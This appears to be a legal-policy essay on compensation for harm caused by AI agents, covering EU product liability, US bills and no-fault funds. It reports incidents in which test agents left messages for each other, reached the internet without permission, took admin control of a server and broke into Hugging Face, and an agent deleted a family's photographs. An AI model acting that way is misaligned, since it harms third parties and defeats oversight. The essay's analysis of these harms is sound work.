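A message from Anthropic telling the police that the tip was false would have been enough to repair the harm here. But such a correction quickly becomes less useful. A detective who takes the tip seriously may spend days on it or question an innocent person, and a later message can't undo that. Fortunately, the spam marking prevented this in Philadelphia, where Anthropic's notice would have come too late.

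Both developers have since published accounts of their agents' behaviour. Anthropic called the impact of its cases minimal in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI calls the Hugging Face intrusion the most severe case of its kind it has found. By 26 September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of activity by its agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026).

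Public disclosure may not reach the victim. A small website may have nobody who reads a developer's incident page, and an entry without names would not help them anyway. *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* (Collins, 2026) describes another small victim, whose case OpenAI kept from the public for weeks. To start repairing the harm, the operator of such a forum would need to know when the agent was there, which accounts it used and what it read, changed or posted. A message that reports only "misaligned agent activity" would leave the operator to search for the damage, possibly without the necessary skills or logs.

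### What a stranger could claim

Victims of these agents who had no contract with OpenAI would have to rely mainly on negligence and on laws against computer intrusion. Hugging Face might have a contract claim because OpenAI was one of its customers. That would depend on the wording of its terms of service, including whether they cover a break-in through other users' accounts. The Modal customer and the owners of the copied datasets probably had no relevant agreement with OpenAI.

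OpenAI's own publications would help a claimant show that the company was careless. In late May, an internal team saw agents leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring alert led responders to one of the hacking tests, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July OpenAI found that agents had gained administrator control of an internal server. It removed some of the weaknesses and resumed the tests two days later. OpenAI writes in its technical report that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but a claimant's lawyer would quote the post it published the same day, where it writes that they "should have".

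The post also contains evidence on causation. OpenAI had software that monitored its models' written reasoning, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI could reply that it improved the monitoring with hindsight after the incident, so the version it had in July might have missed the signs.

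OpenAI could also point to carelessness by the victims. Users of Hugging Face and Organization 1 had left credentials where anyone could find them, and the Modal customer had left its program open. Hugging Face's software for processing uploaded datasets had weaknesses. In an English court, such arguments could at most reduce the damages.

The kind of loss is a bigger problem for a negligence claim. Hugging Face spent money on investigators and staff time, and nobody was injured. Unless a court treated the altered servers as damaged property, the claim would be for pure economic loss, which victims often can't recover in negligence. The owner of a copied dataset may have lost the data's secrecy but no money.

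American computer crime law treats these costs more favourably. Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law Amazon used against Perplexity, victims can sue and prosecutors can bring charges. The Act's definition of loss includes the reasonable cost of responding to an intrusion, assessing the damage and restoring the system. In most cases of this kind, the loss must reach $5,000 within a year. Hugging Face could presumably show a loss of that size easily. A small business that spent 20 hours checking its accounts, at $100 an hour, would have lost $2,000 and could not meet the threshold on its own.

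Intent is the main difficulty. Schneier asked why prosecutors were not charging OpenAI under the Act, and compared the incident to the Morris worm, a program that escaped from a student's experiment in 1988 and spread across the early internet. A reader of his blog replied that prosecutors had proved intent in the Morris case, while OpenAI's conduct looked more like recklessness. Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning about Perplexity, the person who gives an agent its task is the one who accesses the computer, which here would be OpenAI. A court would still have to decide whether OpenAI intended any access to Hugging Face when it told agents to solve a test in a closed environment.

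Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that Europe's rules may not cover the internal model OpenAI blamed for most of the intrusion. In the United States, a draft bill would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, but Congress has not passed it.

### Why a large company can bargain

Hugging Face could press OpenAI because its staff had already detected the agents, reconstructed their actions and found the account they used for storage. When OpenAI called on 20 July, Hugging Face had evidence that OpenAI needed for its own investigation. Hugging Face could also publish what it knew, and a company with the only detailed account of an incident can put pressure on the other side to respond. Fortune (2026) contrasts Hugging Face's 23-page account of 29 July with the seven bullet points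 OpenAI released alongside it. OpenAI promised to publish more of its side in the following weeks.

Delangue also had an audience, and news outlets covered his demands within days. Jer Crane's post about PocketOS similarly drew millions of readers before Railway restored the data. The Australian government and the Philadelphia police had a different kind of influence, because they could criticise a developer in public and expect an answer. Australia could also change the law.

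An individual whose leaked token the agents used has none of this. Such a person may not notice the intrusion, cannot reconstruct thousands of commands and has no evidence to offer OpenAI in exchange for its traces. If checking the account takes three hours, that time may be worth less than a lawyer charges for a first letter. OpenAI could also point out that the person was careless with the token. Joining with other victims would spread the legal costs, but only the companies involved know who the others are.

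Even with its advantages, Hugging Face received only information and cooperation, and no payment was announced. The person behind the Organization 1 account probably didn't negotiate anything, yet OpenAI repaired some of the harm by removing the agents' files. But OpenAI had its own reasons to remove them, because they held stolen credentials and material that agents had used to attack OpenAI's systems as well.

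## The European Union's product liability law

From 9 December 2026, a person in the European Union who loses private files because of a defective AI agent should be able to claim compensation without proving that anyone was careless. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), Directive (EU) 2024/2853, replaces a 1985 law and extends strict liability to software, but gives businesses no right to compensation.

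Article 4 defines software as a product. Recital 13, one of the numbered explanations that help courts interpret the articles, includes AI systems in that definition, whether customers install them or use them over the internet. Information is not a product, so a chatbot's wrong answer about refunds might fall outside the law. An agent that deletes files is easier to treat as a product because running it causes the harm. Article 2 exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a product it sells can be liable for the software's defects.

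The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* moved the cutoff date by a day, so the law applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules. This cutoff is awkward to apply to agents that companies update every few weeks, because under recital 40 a product that is substantially modified by an update counts as new. Replacing the model inside an agent might qualify if it creates a risk the maker had not foreseen, but an ordinary bug fix would not.

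### The deleted family photographs

In February 2026 the venture capitalist Nick Davidov asked Anthropic's agent Claude Cowork to organise his wife's desktop and delete temporary Office files. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441*, Davidov alleged that it instead deleted a folder with about 15 years of family photographs. Futurism quotes a screenshot in which the agent wrote that its script had run a deletion command on a folder it had wrongly treated as empty. NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack* reports that the folder held more than 15,000 photos. The command bypassed the Trash, and standard recovery tools failed, but Apple support helped restore the files through iCloud Drive.

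The new rules come too late for Davidov, so suppose the same thing happens to a couple in Munich in 2027, with an agent first sold that year. Article 6 covers the destruction or corruption of data "not used for professional purposes", which includes family photographs. The wife can claim even if only her husband used the agent and she has no contract with its maker, because Article 5 protects any natural person (a human being, not a company) who suffers damage from a defective product.

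If the couple get their pictures back from a backup for free, they may have nothing to claim for. Under Recital 20, deleted data does not automatically cause a material loss when the victim can retrieve it at no cost or a company restores it. Deployers therefore have a reason to keep copies, since restoring a folder may cost them less than a lawsuit.

Suppose instead that there is no backup. A laboratory charges €1,200 to recover 5,000 of the 15,000 photographs. The couple can claim the €1,200, because recital 20 includes the cost of recovering data. The other 10,000 photographs have no market price, and nobody can photograph the wedding again.

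The directive leaves the calculation of compensation to national law, and Article 6 covers non-material losses only as far as national law does. The law firm Covington (2025, updated August 2026) reports that Germany's draft applied general civil-law principles to such losses. Section 253 of the German Civil Code largely limits such compensation to injuries to a person's body, health, freedom or sexual self-determination. The couple would therefore probably receive €1,200 but nothing for losing the pictures they miss most.

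They might receive more if the loss made one of them ill. Article 6 treats medically recognised damage to psychological health as personal injury, but under recital 21 the damage has to affect the person's general state of health, so ordinary grief over lost pictures would not be enough.

### What makes an agent defective

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Under Recital 30, the test is the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect, not the product's fitness for use. An agent that permanently erases private photographs when asked to remove temporary files is probably unsafe, while one that gives folders unhelpful names works badly but is not unsafe.

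According to recital 31, warning users that an agent makes mistakes cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. Recital 32 adds that a manufacturer who designs a product "with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. European legislators have largely ruled out an agent's autonomy as an excuse, while English courts have yet to decide how far it affects liability in negligence.

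No court has decided how much safety the public may expect from an agent with access to a whole computer. Under Article 7(3), a safer update does not by itself prove that the earlier version was defective, so a company can add a confirmation step after an accident without conceding liability.

### Court-ordered disclosure of evidence

The couple know that their folder is gone, but the maker may have the log of what the agent did. Under Article 9, a claimant must first present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. A screenshot of the agent's admission would probably be enough. If the claimant asks, the court then requires the defendant to disclose the relevant evidence it has. For an agent, this could include the instruction it received, the commands it ran and the maker's safety tests.

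A court can also require the evidence in a form that is easy to understand. Under Recital 42, the evidence includes documents that the defendant must create by compiling what it has, such as a readable timeline drawn from thousands of log entries.

The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can restrict access to trade secrets. The maker can request evidence too, perhaps the rest of the user's conversation or signs that the photographs were for work. But Article 9 applies only between the parties to a lawsuit, so it doesn't help victims discover whose agent harmed them. National law governs disclosure by anyone else, such as a hosting company that nobody has sued.

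National courts may also use the power differently. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that the Belgian government acknowledges that the new duty goes beyond Belgium's existing rules on producing documents. According to Covington, Denmark's draft expressly lets courts order parties to compile new documents. Finland's draft limits orders to how existing evidence is presented and rules out fines for refusing.

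### When a court presumes a defect or its effect

Article 10 requires the claimant to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. It also lists when courts must presume a defect or a causal link, though the company can rebut each presumption.

| What the court presumes | Condition | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| A defect, Article 10(2)(a) | The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence. | The maker withholds the agent's log. |
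| A defect, Article 10(2)(b) | The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm. | The law requires the agent to keep a log, but it cannot. |
| A defect, Article 10(2)(c) | An obvious malfunction causes the damage in foreseeable use. | The agent erases a folder that nobody mentioned. |
| The causal link, Article 10(3) | The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect. | The agent is known to delete the wrong folders, and a folder is missing. |
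| Either or both, Article 10(4) | Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and the claimant shows that a defect or causal link is likely. | Proof would require an explanation of the model's inner workings. |

The malfunction rule may be harder to use for agents than for the exploding glass bottle in recital 46, because a user might have asked for the action that caused the harm. The maker could argue that the agent cleared the desktop because it was told to, and the couple would need the original instruction to show otherwise.

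Article 10(4) is useful when even the maker cannot explain the deletion. Under recital 48, a claimant has to show that a defect or causal link is likely, but does not have to describe the AI system's characteristics or show how they make proof harder. Reed Smith notes that the Finnish and Swedish proposals use less demanding language than "excessive difficulties". If courts accept that wording, the couple could find it easier to win in Stockholm than in Munich.

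### Which companies can be sued

Article 8 makes the manufacturer liable, and Article 4 defines "manufacturer" to include anyone who puts their own name or trademark on a product. A deployer that sells an agent under its own brand is therefore a manufacturer, even if it rents the model from a developer. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) draws the same conclusion for companies that sell agents. The developer may be liable too, as the manufacturer of a defective component.

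If the manufacturer is outside the Union, the injured person can also claim against the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative inside it. If the claimant cannot identify any of these companies in the Union, a distributor becomes liable unless it names one of them, or its own supplier, within a month. Under Article 12, companies liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable, so the couple can collect the full €1,200 from whichever company is easiest to reach.

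Article 15 prevents companies from using contracts to limit what they owe an injured person. The liability caps in standard AI terms would therefore not reduce a valid claim. But the caps still apply between companies, so hundreds of claims over one faulty model could ruin a small deployer that cannot recover the money from the developer.

### Defences and time limits

The company must prove any defence it uses under Article 11. It can normally avoid liability if the defect probably arose after it put the product on the market, but not if the defect comes from software or updates still within its control. Since companies usually run and update agents themselves, this defence will rarely help them. A developer sued over its model can argue that the defect lies in the deployer's design, for example if the deployer gave the agent unrestricted access to delete files.

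A company can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Recital 52 sets the standard at the most advanced knowledge accessible, whatever the company knew. Public reports of agents deleting the wrong files go back to at least 2025, so a maker would struggle to show that this failure was undiscoverable in 2027. Article 18 lets member states restrict the defence. Covington lists nine states that keep it, including Germany and the Netherlands, while Finland's draft law leaves it out.

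Under Article 13, an outsider's contribution does not reduce the maker's liability. If a defective agent obeys instructions hidden in a web page and deletes the photographs, the maker owes the couple full compensation. Carelessness by the injured person can reduce or eliminate the compensation. A maker might argue that it was careless to give an agent access to the only copy of 15 years of pictures.

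Article 16 gives claimants three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. Under Article 17, the right to sue normally ends ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years for injuries that emerge slowly. A substantial modification to the product starts a new ten-year period.

### A company's lost database

If the same agent ran the same command on a company's computer and erased its customer database, the company would get no compensation under the directive. Article 5 gives rights only to natural persons, and Article 6 excludes data used for professional purposes. For a business like PocketOS, the contracts and their liability caps would matter as much as before.

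Self-employed people are natural persons, but they cannot claim for lost work files either. A wedding photographer who loses a folder of customers' pictures has no claim under the directive, and the customers probably don't either, because the photographer was using the pictures professionally. Recital 22 excludes data used even partly for work, but the directive covers physical property used both privately and for work. If a defective charger burns a laptop that a teacher uses for both, the teacher can claim for the laptop but not for the lesson plans on it.

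According to recital 22, legislators excluded professional data because they wanted to compensate only natural persons and feared too many lawsuits. One faulty update could delete records at thousands of companies. Large companies can also negotiate contracts, make backups and buy insurance. This last argument is less convincing for the photographer, who probably accepts the same standard terms as any family but loses the protection of Article 15.

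### Losses that remain outside

Recital 24 excludes pure economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination as grounds for a claim. If the boiler firm's tenant lived in the EU and a defect in the office assistant left the flat without heating, the tenant could not claim for a hotel bill alone but might be able to claim for an illness caused by the cold.

| Loss | Position under the directive |
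|---|---|
| The tenant falls ill from the cold. | Covered as personal injury, including lost income. |
| A frozen pipe bursts over the tenant's furniture. | Covered as property damage, with no minimum amount. |
| The tenant buys electric heaters but suffers no injury or property damage. | Not covered, because the loss is purely economic. |
| A shopping agent buys an unwanted coat. | Not covered. The user may cancel the order or dispute the payment. |
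| An agent copies private letters without damaging the originals. | Not covered. Data protection law may provide compensation. |

The directive does not cover an agent that mismanages somebody's money, for the same reason it does not cover the heaters. ActuIA contrasts the directive with the practice of JPMorgan, a bank that makes customers bear the losses from its AI agent. The ban on liability caps would not help such a customer, because it applies only to claims the directive allows.

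National law can fill some of these gaps. Article 2 preserves claims based on contract or fault, and Article 8(5) lets states use compensation schemes for victims who cannot collect from anyone. But Article 3 generally forbids states to make their product liability rules stricter or more lenient than the directive's. Denmark wants to keep a separate rule that makes distributors pay unless they prove they were not at fault. The law firm Reed Smith expects that courts may have to decide whether the directive allows this.

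### Which countries are ready

A directive does not apply directly to companies, so each member state has to transpose it into national law, in this case by 9 December 2026. Reed Smith found that by late summer only three of the 27 had finished. Hungary passed its law in December 2025, Lithuania in June 2026 and Croatia in July. Twelve others had drafts and seven had taken early steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

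Hausding (2026) reported in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, on the Bundestag's website, that Germany's parliament had scheduled its vote for 8 October. *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), a press release from the governing coalition, confirms that the law passed that week. Nicolas (2026) reports in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that the German rules for apps, software and AI start on 9 December. A family in a country that misses the deadline may have to rely on older national rules until its parliament acts.

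### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. Businesses could also have used these rules to claim for any loss that national law compensates. A company whose database was deleted would still have had to prove fault, but with more help than it has now.

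The Commission withdrew the proposed directive in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, links the withdrawal to the Commission's drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive. Soares (2026), in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*, reports that Commissioner Jozef Síkela told Parliament during a debate on AI on 22 October 2026 that the Commission had supported the directive, but the Council, where national governments sit, was reluctant and no agreement was in sight.

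Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the AI Act, the Union's main safety law for AI, argues that fines can punish a company without compensating its victims. He adds that fault and causation are hard to prove when an AI system makes decisions autonomously. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, says that some members of parliament see gaps in protection for both people and businesses when AI companies' experiments cause harm.

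Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook and that European developers are falling behind American and Chinese competitors. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, has also called the AI Act sufficient for the risks of autonomous agents. Neither of them answers Benifei's objection about compensation. Síkela's defence is stronger because he also cited the new product liability rules, which do entitle people to compensation, though not for a lost business database.

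The Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak compared AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's home, where everyone would hold the manufacturer liable. The new directive already treats an agent that destroys a family's photographs in much the same way. Van Sparrentak proposes a liability act that would also cover testing and development. Under Article 11 of the directive, a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed its product on the market nor put it into service. OpenAI could probably use this defence for the test agents that broke into Hugging Face. According to Stanciuc, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has since suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

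## United States proposals: developer liability, legal protection and no-fault funds

The United States has no federal law written for harm from AI agents, and Congress has so far produced only bills and drafts. State courts make most of the law of civil wrongs. In *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Haykel (2025) describes three approaches lawmakers could take. They could make companies pay for the harm, give companies immunity from lawsuits in exchange for accepting audits or disclosing how their systems work, or set up a fund that pays victims regardless of who was at fault.

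The table compares developer liability in the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), legal protection in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), and no-fault compensation in the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, a federal fund that has paid claims since the 1980s.

| | AI LEAD Act | Illinois SB 3444 | Vaccine programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The developer, or sometimes the deployer | Usually not the developer, so the victim may bear the loss | Vaccine makers, through a tax on each dose |
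| What a victim must show | Carelessness, a broken promise or a defect, and that it caused the harm | That the developer acted intentionally or recklessly | An injury on an official list, or proof that the vaccine caused it |
| How long payment takes | Often years, if the developer contests the claim | Often years, if the claim survives at all | 240 days by law, often years in practice |
| Who is left out | Victims who cannot afford to sue or whose defendant has no money | Victims of ordinary carelessness | People with minor injuries or without proof of the cause |

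### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act on 29 September 2025. The bill would treat AI systems as products. A victim could win by proving that the developer designed the system carelessly, gave inadequate warnings or broke an explicit promise about it. A victim could also win by proving that the system was defective and unreasonably dangerous. Liability would then be strict, meaning the developer would have to pay even if it "exercised all possible care".

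The bill counts "financial or reputational injury" as harm, so the boiler firm's tenant could claim for the electric heaters, and the landlord could claim for the false report of unpaid bills. A self-employed photographer could claim for lost work files, which the European directive excludes.

They would still have to prove their case, which for an alleged design defect normally means showing that a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk. In the boiler case, the alternative could be a confirmation step before the agent deletes 400 records. The developer could not defend itself by saying that nobody designed the agent to behave this way, because the bill's definition of design includes "unexpected skills or behaviors". A court could also infer a defect from the accident itself if accidents of that kind ordinarily result from defects.

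The title of section 101 of the bill refers to harm "to business or consumer", but section 301 gives the right to sue only to individuals, groups of individuals and attorneys general. Read literally, the bill would not let companies sue, so PocketOS could not use it to sue over its deleted database. The drafters may not have intended to exclude companies, since elsewhere they define a "person" to include corporations.

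Section 201 would make contract terms unenforceable if they unreasonably limit liability. A court would have to decide whether a $2,400 cap is unreasonable when the customer has lost $150,000. Victims could sue within four years of when they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause. They could also sue over harm that occurred before the law took effect.

None of this would make payment quick. Moffatt waited almost 15 months for an order in a simple claim against an airline, and a federal lawsuit with technical experts would probably take longer.

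The online bill tracker PolicySoup lists the AI LEAD Act as still in the Senate Judiciary Committee. The bill will lapse in early January 2027, when the current Congress ends, unless both chambers pass it first.

### When the victim is partly at fault

In some American states, a user who proves that a developer was careless can still get nothing if the user was partly to blame. Haykel sorts the states' rules on shared blame into four groups, leaving out South Dakota, which has its own rule. Suppose an agent loses a user $10,000 and a court finds the user 50% at fault for giving the agent too much access.

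| Rule on the victim's own fault | Where it applies | Award at 50% fault | Award at 60% fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any fault bars the claim | Four states and the District of Columbia | $0 | $0 |
| Fault of 50% or more bars the claim | 10 states | $0 | $0 |
| Fault of 51% or more bars the claim | 23 states | $5,000 | $0 |
| Fault only reduces the award | 12 states | $5,000 | $4,000 |

Haykel expects developers to argue that users share at least half the blame. Operator's developer could point out, for example, that Fowler had logged the agent into a grocery account with stored payment details. The AI LEAD Act has no rule on victims' own fault, so courts would have to decide whether state rules on shared fault apply to claims under it. Those rules are less of a threat to the tenant without heating, who never used the agent.

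### The SAFE AI Act and other drafts

Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November 2026. The press release from Jacobs's office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), mentions civil penalties, which normally go to the government, but does not mention compensation.

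The draft text followed on 2 December. It would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). This would help the people who now have the weakest claims. Hugging Face, which OpenAI's test agents broke into, would be an obvious claimant. The tenant would be another, provided the law covers purely financial losses. PocketOS was using the agent itself, so it would probably still have to rely on its contracts, but the customers who found no rental car might be able to claim.

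An unintended action may also be easier to prove than a defect, because a court can compare the instruction with what the agent did. A third party would still need to get the instruction and the log from the user and the deployer.

The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft, a text that lawmakers circulate for comment before introducing a bill. Hashim and colleagues call it the strongest of three major proposals for regulating advanced AI, but note that most of its measures would take effect only 18 months after enactment. Even if Congress passed it in mid-2027, victims might have to wait until the end of 2028 to use it.

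Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties want makers and users of advanced AI to face civil and criminal liability when people misuse it. Criminal liability could punish a company without compensating anyone it harmed.

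A federal law could also leave victims worse off if it overrode state laws that gave them stronger claims. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies but override state AI laws. The AI LEAD Act and the SAFE AI Act would let states keep stronger protections.

### Immunity in exchange for disclosure

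Illinois's SB 3444 would protect developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models, from liability for "critical harms", which in bills of this kind usually means disasters with many deaths or enormous damage. A developer is protected if it didn't cause the harm intentionally or recklessly and has published a safety protocol and a transparency report. The bill's text on the Illinois General Assembly's website requires the protocol to explain how the developer tests for critical risks, how it reduces them and whether outsiders assess its work.

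A developer would also qualify by accepting the European Union's safety requirements or making a suitable agreement with a federal agency. The protection would end if the federal government adopted overlapping rules. The bill dates from 4 February 2026 and does not appear to have passed.

This is the worst of the three approaches for victims. A person injured because a developer was merely careless could get nothing from it, however good the evidence. The bill does require documents that could help someone who alleges recklessness, by showing which precautions the developer promised and then ignored.

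The argument for immunity is that companies will reveal more about their safety work if nobody can use those disclosures against them in court. Auditors and customers could then find problems before anyone is hurt, and most people would rather avoid an injury than receive money for it. Haykel doubts that AI safety is mature enough to justify giving companies immunity in return for disclosure. Operator bought the eggs even though OpenAI had built safeguards to stop it from buying things without permission and had cleared it for limited release.

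Under the May 2025 version of California's SB 813, as Haykel describes it, the state's attorney general would license private organisations to certify developers. A certified developer would have a defence in California lawsuits over personal injury or property damage. The certifying organisations would need developers as paying clients, so they might compete by being lenient. The attorney general could withdraw a licence but might lack the expertise to recognise outdated tests. Certification would be voluntary, so the developers with the worst practices could choose not to seek it.

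The federal RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, would protect a developer from liability only when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses its system. According to VentureBeat's *Senators RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data*, the developer would have to publish its evaluation methods, known failures and instructions to the model, and update them within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a flaw. Victims could still sue the professional, who would stay liable to patients or clients, and many professionals carry insurance for such claims. The boiler firm's tenant has no comparable professional to sue.

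Haykel suggests narrower forms of immunity. One would cap the damages a certified developer owes. Another would block only claims by customers with a contract, so strangers could still sue. The second is much better for victims such as the tenant, who never agreed to take the risk. But developers' contracts already limit what they owe customers, so this immunity might not persuade many of them to accept an audit.

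### Funds that pay without fault

In a no-fault scheme, victims don't have to prove that anybody was careless or that a product was defective. Haykel's main American examples are car insurance in twelve states and the vaccine programme, which has paid more than $4 billion.

Congress created the vaccine programme in 1986. A tax on each vaccine dose funds it, at 75 cents for each disease the dose protects against. An injured person files a claim against the government in the Court of Federal Claims, where an official called a special master decides it. A table set out in law lists injuries for each vaccine and how soon the first symptoms must appear. If the injury and its timing match the table, the law presumes that the vaccine caused the injury unless the government proves another cause. If they don't match, the person has to prove that the vaccine caused the injury, often with medical experts.

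The programme pays for medical care and lost earnings, and up to $250,000 for pain and suffering. It excludes most injuries that last six months or less. It can also pay the claimant's lawyer when a reasonable claim fails, which makes doubtful or modest cases easier to bring. The law sets a target of 240 days for a decision, but disputes over causation often take years. The law also protects vaccine makers from most lawsuits in exchange for paying the tax, so the programme combines a no-fault fund with immunity.

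A similar fund for agents could list permanent file deletion, unauthorised payments and cancelled bookings as harms it covers. Someone whose files were deleted would have to show a log of the agent running the command, but not explain why the agent ran it. AI companies could pay a charge into the fund for each subscription. The tenant would receive money for the heaters only if lawmakers also listed indirect losses, and the landlord would still need somebody to correct the false report.

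Haykel sees a serious obstacle in the lack of data on how often agents cause each kind of harm. If a fund set its charges by assuming one deleted database a year per 1,000 businesses and the true rate were one in 100, it could pay only a tenth of the losses. Haykel recommends collecting incident reports and starting with a narrow trial, such as one covering unauthorised transactions by financial agents above a minimum amount, which might exclude Fowler's $31 egg purchase.

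If membership were voluntary, companies with safe agents could leave to avoid paying for their competitors' accidents, and the fund would have to charge the remaining companies more. A compulsory charge would prevent this, but if every company paid the same amount, none would save money by making its agents safer.

The federal Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund handles this better because it can pay victims when the company responsible for a spill cannot or will not, then try to recover the money from that company. Victims don't have to wait for the fund's dispute with the company to end, and a company with money still has a reason to prevent spills. Under the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, a hotel can claim profits lost because oil spoiled a nearby beach, even if no oil reached the hotel's own property. A fund for harm caused by AI agents could compensate the tenant under the same rule.

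### A defendant who cannot pay

A victim can prove everything the law requires and still recover little because the company has no money. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. Having no money also gives the company less reason to be careful.

A hypothetical AI company has $50 million in assets and an agent with a 1% chance of causing $500 million in harm. The company can remove the risk for $2 million.

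| | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm to other people | 1% of $500 million | $5 million |
| Expected payment by the company | 1% of $50 million | $0.5 million |
| Cost of removing the risk | | $2 million |

Society would gain from spending $2 million to avoid an expected loss of $5 million. But a company that considers only its own money will not spend it to reduce its own expected loss by $0.5 million. If the accident happens, the victims will share at most $50 million, or ten cents for every dollar they lost, before legal costs.

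Strict liability alone doesn't solve this. It makes the claim easier to prove, but the company still has only $50 million, and the owners of a limited company normally don't have to pay the rest themselves.

Under section 302 of the AI LEAD Act, if a developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the victim can hold the deployer liable for what the developer would have owed. This might work for a $150,000 loss, but it would do little for a $500 million loss. A deployer with $5 million in assets would be ruined, and the victims would still receive only 11 cents per dollar.

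The bill also defines "deployer" much more broadly than usual, to include anyone who uses an AI system for their own personal or commercial purposes. If the software company behind the office assistant went bankrupt, the tenant might be able to claim from the boiler firm for the software company's defect. The boiler firm would have a right to reimbursement from the software company, but it would recover little from a bankrupt company.

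### Weil's case for strict liability and punitive damages

The law professor Gabriel Weil addresses companies that cannot pay the damages they owe in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Weil starts from the problem that nobody yet knows how to make the most capable AI systems reliably safe, so a developer can take every established precaution and still expose strangers to a serious risk. Under negligence law, those strangers bear the loss if the harm occurs.

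Strict liability would give developers a reason to look for new safeguards or delay a release, even when no court would find them negligent for not doing so. Weil argues that courts could impose strict liability by treating the development of advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, as they already treat blasting with explosives. Calo's doubts about strict liability, which Axios reported, also apply here.

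Weil's second proposal concerns disasters too large for any company to pay for. When a failure causes less harm but could have caused such a disaster, courts would award punitive damages, which are payments on top of compensation. Courts usually require malicious or reckless conduct before awarding these damages, but Weil would drop that requirement here.

Suppose the flaw in the $50 million company's agent also has a 10% chance of causing a smaller, $1 million accident, and that only one of the two accidents can happen. Without punitive damages, the company's expected payments total $0.6 million. The company could not pay $450 million of the larger harm, which at a 1% chance is an expected loss of $4.5 million. A court could charge the company for that loss by adding $45 million in punitive damages if the smaller accident happens, because 10% of $45 million is $4.5 million. The company's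 expected payments would then rise to $5.1 million, so it would spend $2 million to remove the flaw.

This makes the company careful, but it does not fully compensate the victims of a disaster. If the large accident happened first, those victims would share only $50 million. If the small one happened first, its victims would receive $46 million for a $1 million loss, leaving the company with $4 million for anyone it harmed later. Lawmakers could put the punitive damages into a fund for later victims. Several states already take a share of such awards.

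The US Constitution may also prevent such an award. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be lawful. The award in this example is 45 times the compensation. Judges can consider harm that was likely but did not happen, but it is hard to call a disaster likely when its chance was 1%.

The Future of Life Institute's *Strict liability model bill* (2026), which state legislators can copy, would let victims of catastrophic harm obtain a remedy "without proving negligence, defect, or absence of human control". They would have six years to sue after discovering their injury, according to the institute's *Strict liability model bill one pager* (2026). The bill would not help PocketOS or the tenant, because it covers only catastrophes.

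### Causation, open models and small firms

Critics object that strict liability still requires victims to prove which part of the agent's supply chain caused the harm. Haykel proposes shifting some of this burden to developers. If a victim shows that an agent caused the injury by departing from published reliability methods or good industry practice, the court would presume the developer liable. The developer could avoid liability by proving that it met the relevant standards or, where none exist, maintained reasonable safeguards.

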